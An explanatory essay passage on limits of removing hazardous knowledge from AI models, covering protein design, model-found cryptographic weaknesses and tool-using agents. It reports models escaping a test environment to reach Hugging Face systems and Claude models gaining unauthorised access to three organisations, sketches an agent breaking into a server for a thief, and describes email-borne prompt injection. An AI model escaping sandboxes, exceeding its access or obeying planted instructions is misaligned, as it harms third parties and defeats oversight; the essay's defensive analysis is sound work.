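In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Many medicines work by binding to a chosen target. The experiments show that a model can produce useful biological designs that it could not have copied from its training data, though they don't show that the models could design anything harmful. A developer who wanted to prevent this by removing knowledge would have to remove much of the model's biology, or its ability to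 reason about it.

Cryptography is a clearer case because the new knowledge was itself sensitive. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found using a model not released to the public. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details of both.

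Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing models it had not released, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. These weaknesses come from the mathematics of the methods themselves, so they were there before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

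Filtering the training data could not have kept these weaknesses out, because the data contained no description of them. Deleting the findings from a model's weights afterwards would achieve little if the model could find them again. A developer could try to remove the ability to find them, but that ability is mostly mathematical, and defenders need it to check whether a cipher is safe.

Withholding can work here because it only needs to last for a limited time. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Once everybody has moved, publishing the weaknesses would do much less harm, though anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might still be able to read some of them. Secrecy may fail before then, because two companies made such discoveries separately and, as they point out,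 laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

People can't fix their bodies' vulnerability to a pathogen the way they can update software or replace a weak cipher. A vaccine may take years to develop, and some people will never get it. A provider that withholds a discovery about such a vulnerability may therefore have to withhold it indefinitely.

### When the model does the work itself

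Filters for hazardous knowledge usually look for text that a person could learn from. An *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, can do harm without producing such text for its user. Suppose a thief tells an agent to fetch a customer list from a company's server. The agent finds a security flaw, breaks in, copies the list and replies, "The file is in your folder." The thief learns nothing about the flaw, and a filter checking the reply for attack instructions finds none.

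This has happened without a theft. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' actions harmed these organisations, and the harm would have been the same if the models had never described their methods to anyone.

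Training a model to refuse harmful tasks helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Anthropic gave its models 61 cyber-related requests that broke its rules, such as writing malicious software, and ran each request ten times. Opus 5.5 refused 81 per cent of the time. In a separate test where it could control a computer, it refused 79.5 per cent of 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and collecting people's data without permission. Both tests left out the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the model would comply less often when customers use it there.

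Refusal also doesn't help when the task looks innocent. An attacker can hide instructions, such as to forward private messages to a stranger, in an email that an agent reads while sorting its owner's inbox. The owner has asked for nothing harmful, so the agent has no reason to refuse the task. The most robust Claude models now resist most such attacks. In one test, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5.5.

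Agents can also run laboratory experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. A person can request an experiment without knowing the procedure or being told it. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and they don't establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. But if such laboratories become common, the difficulty that Hong and colleagues found novices have with bench work will offer less protection.

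A safeguard for agents has to examine what they do as well as what they write. A provider can check each command before it runs, cut off network access that the task doesn't need, and require a person to approve anything hard to reverse. An automated laboratory can screen every requested experiment, whether a person or an AI wrote the request. These checks can miss harm spread over many ordinary-looking steps, so they have to consider the whole task. Removing knowledge of one known software flaw from the weights would not have stopped the models that reached Hugging Face, because they used a flaw that nobody had reported.
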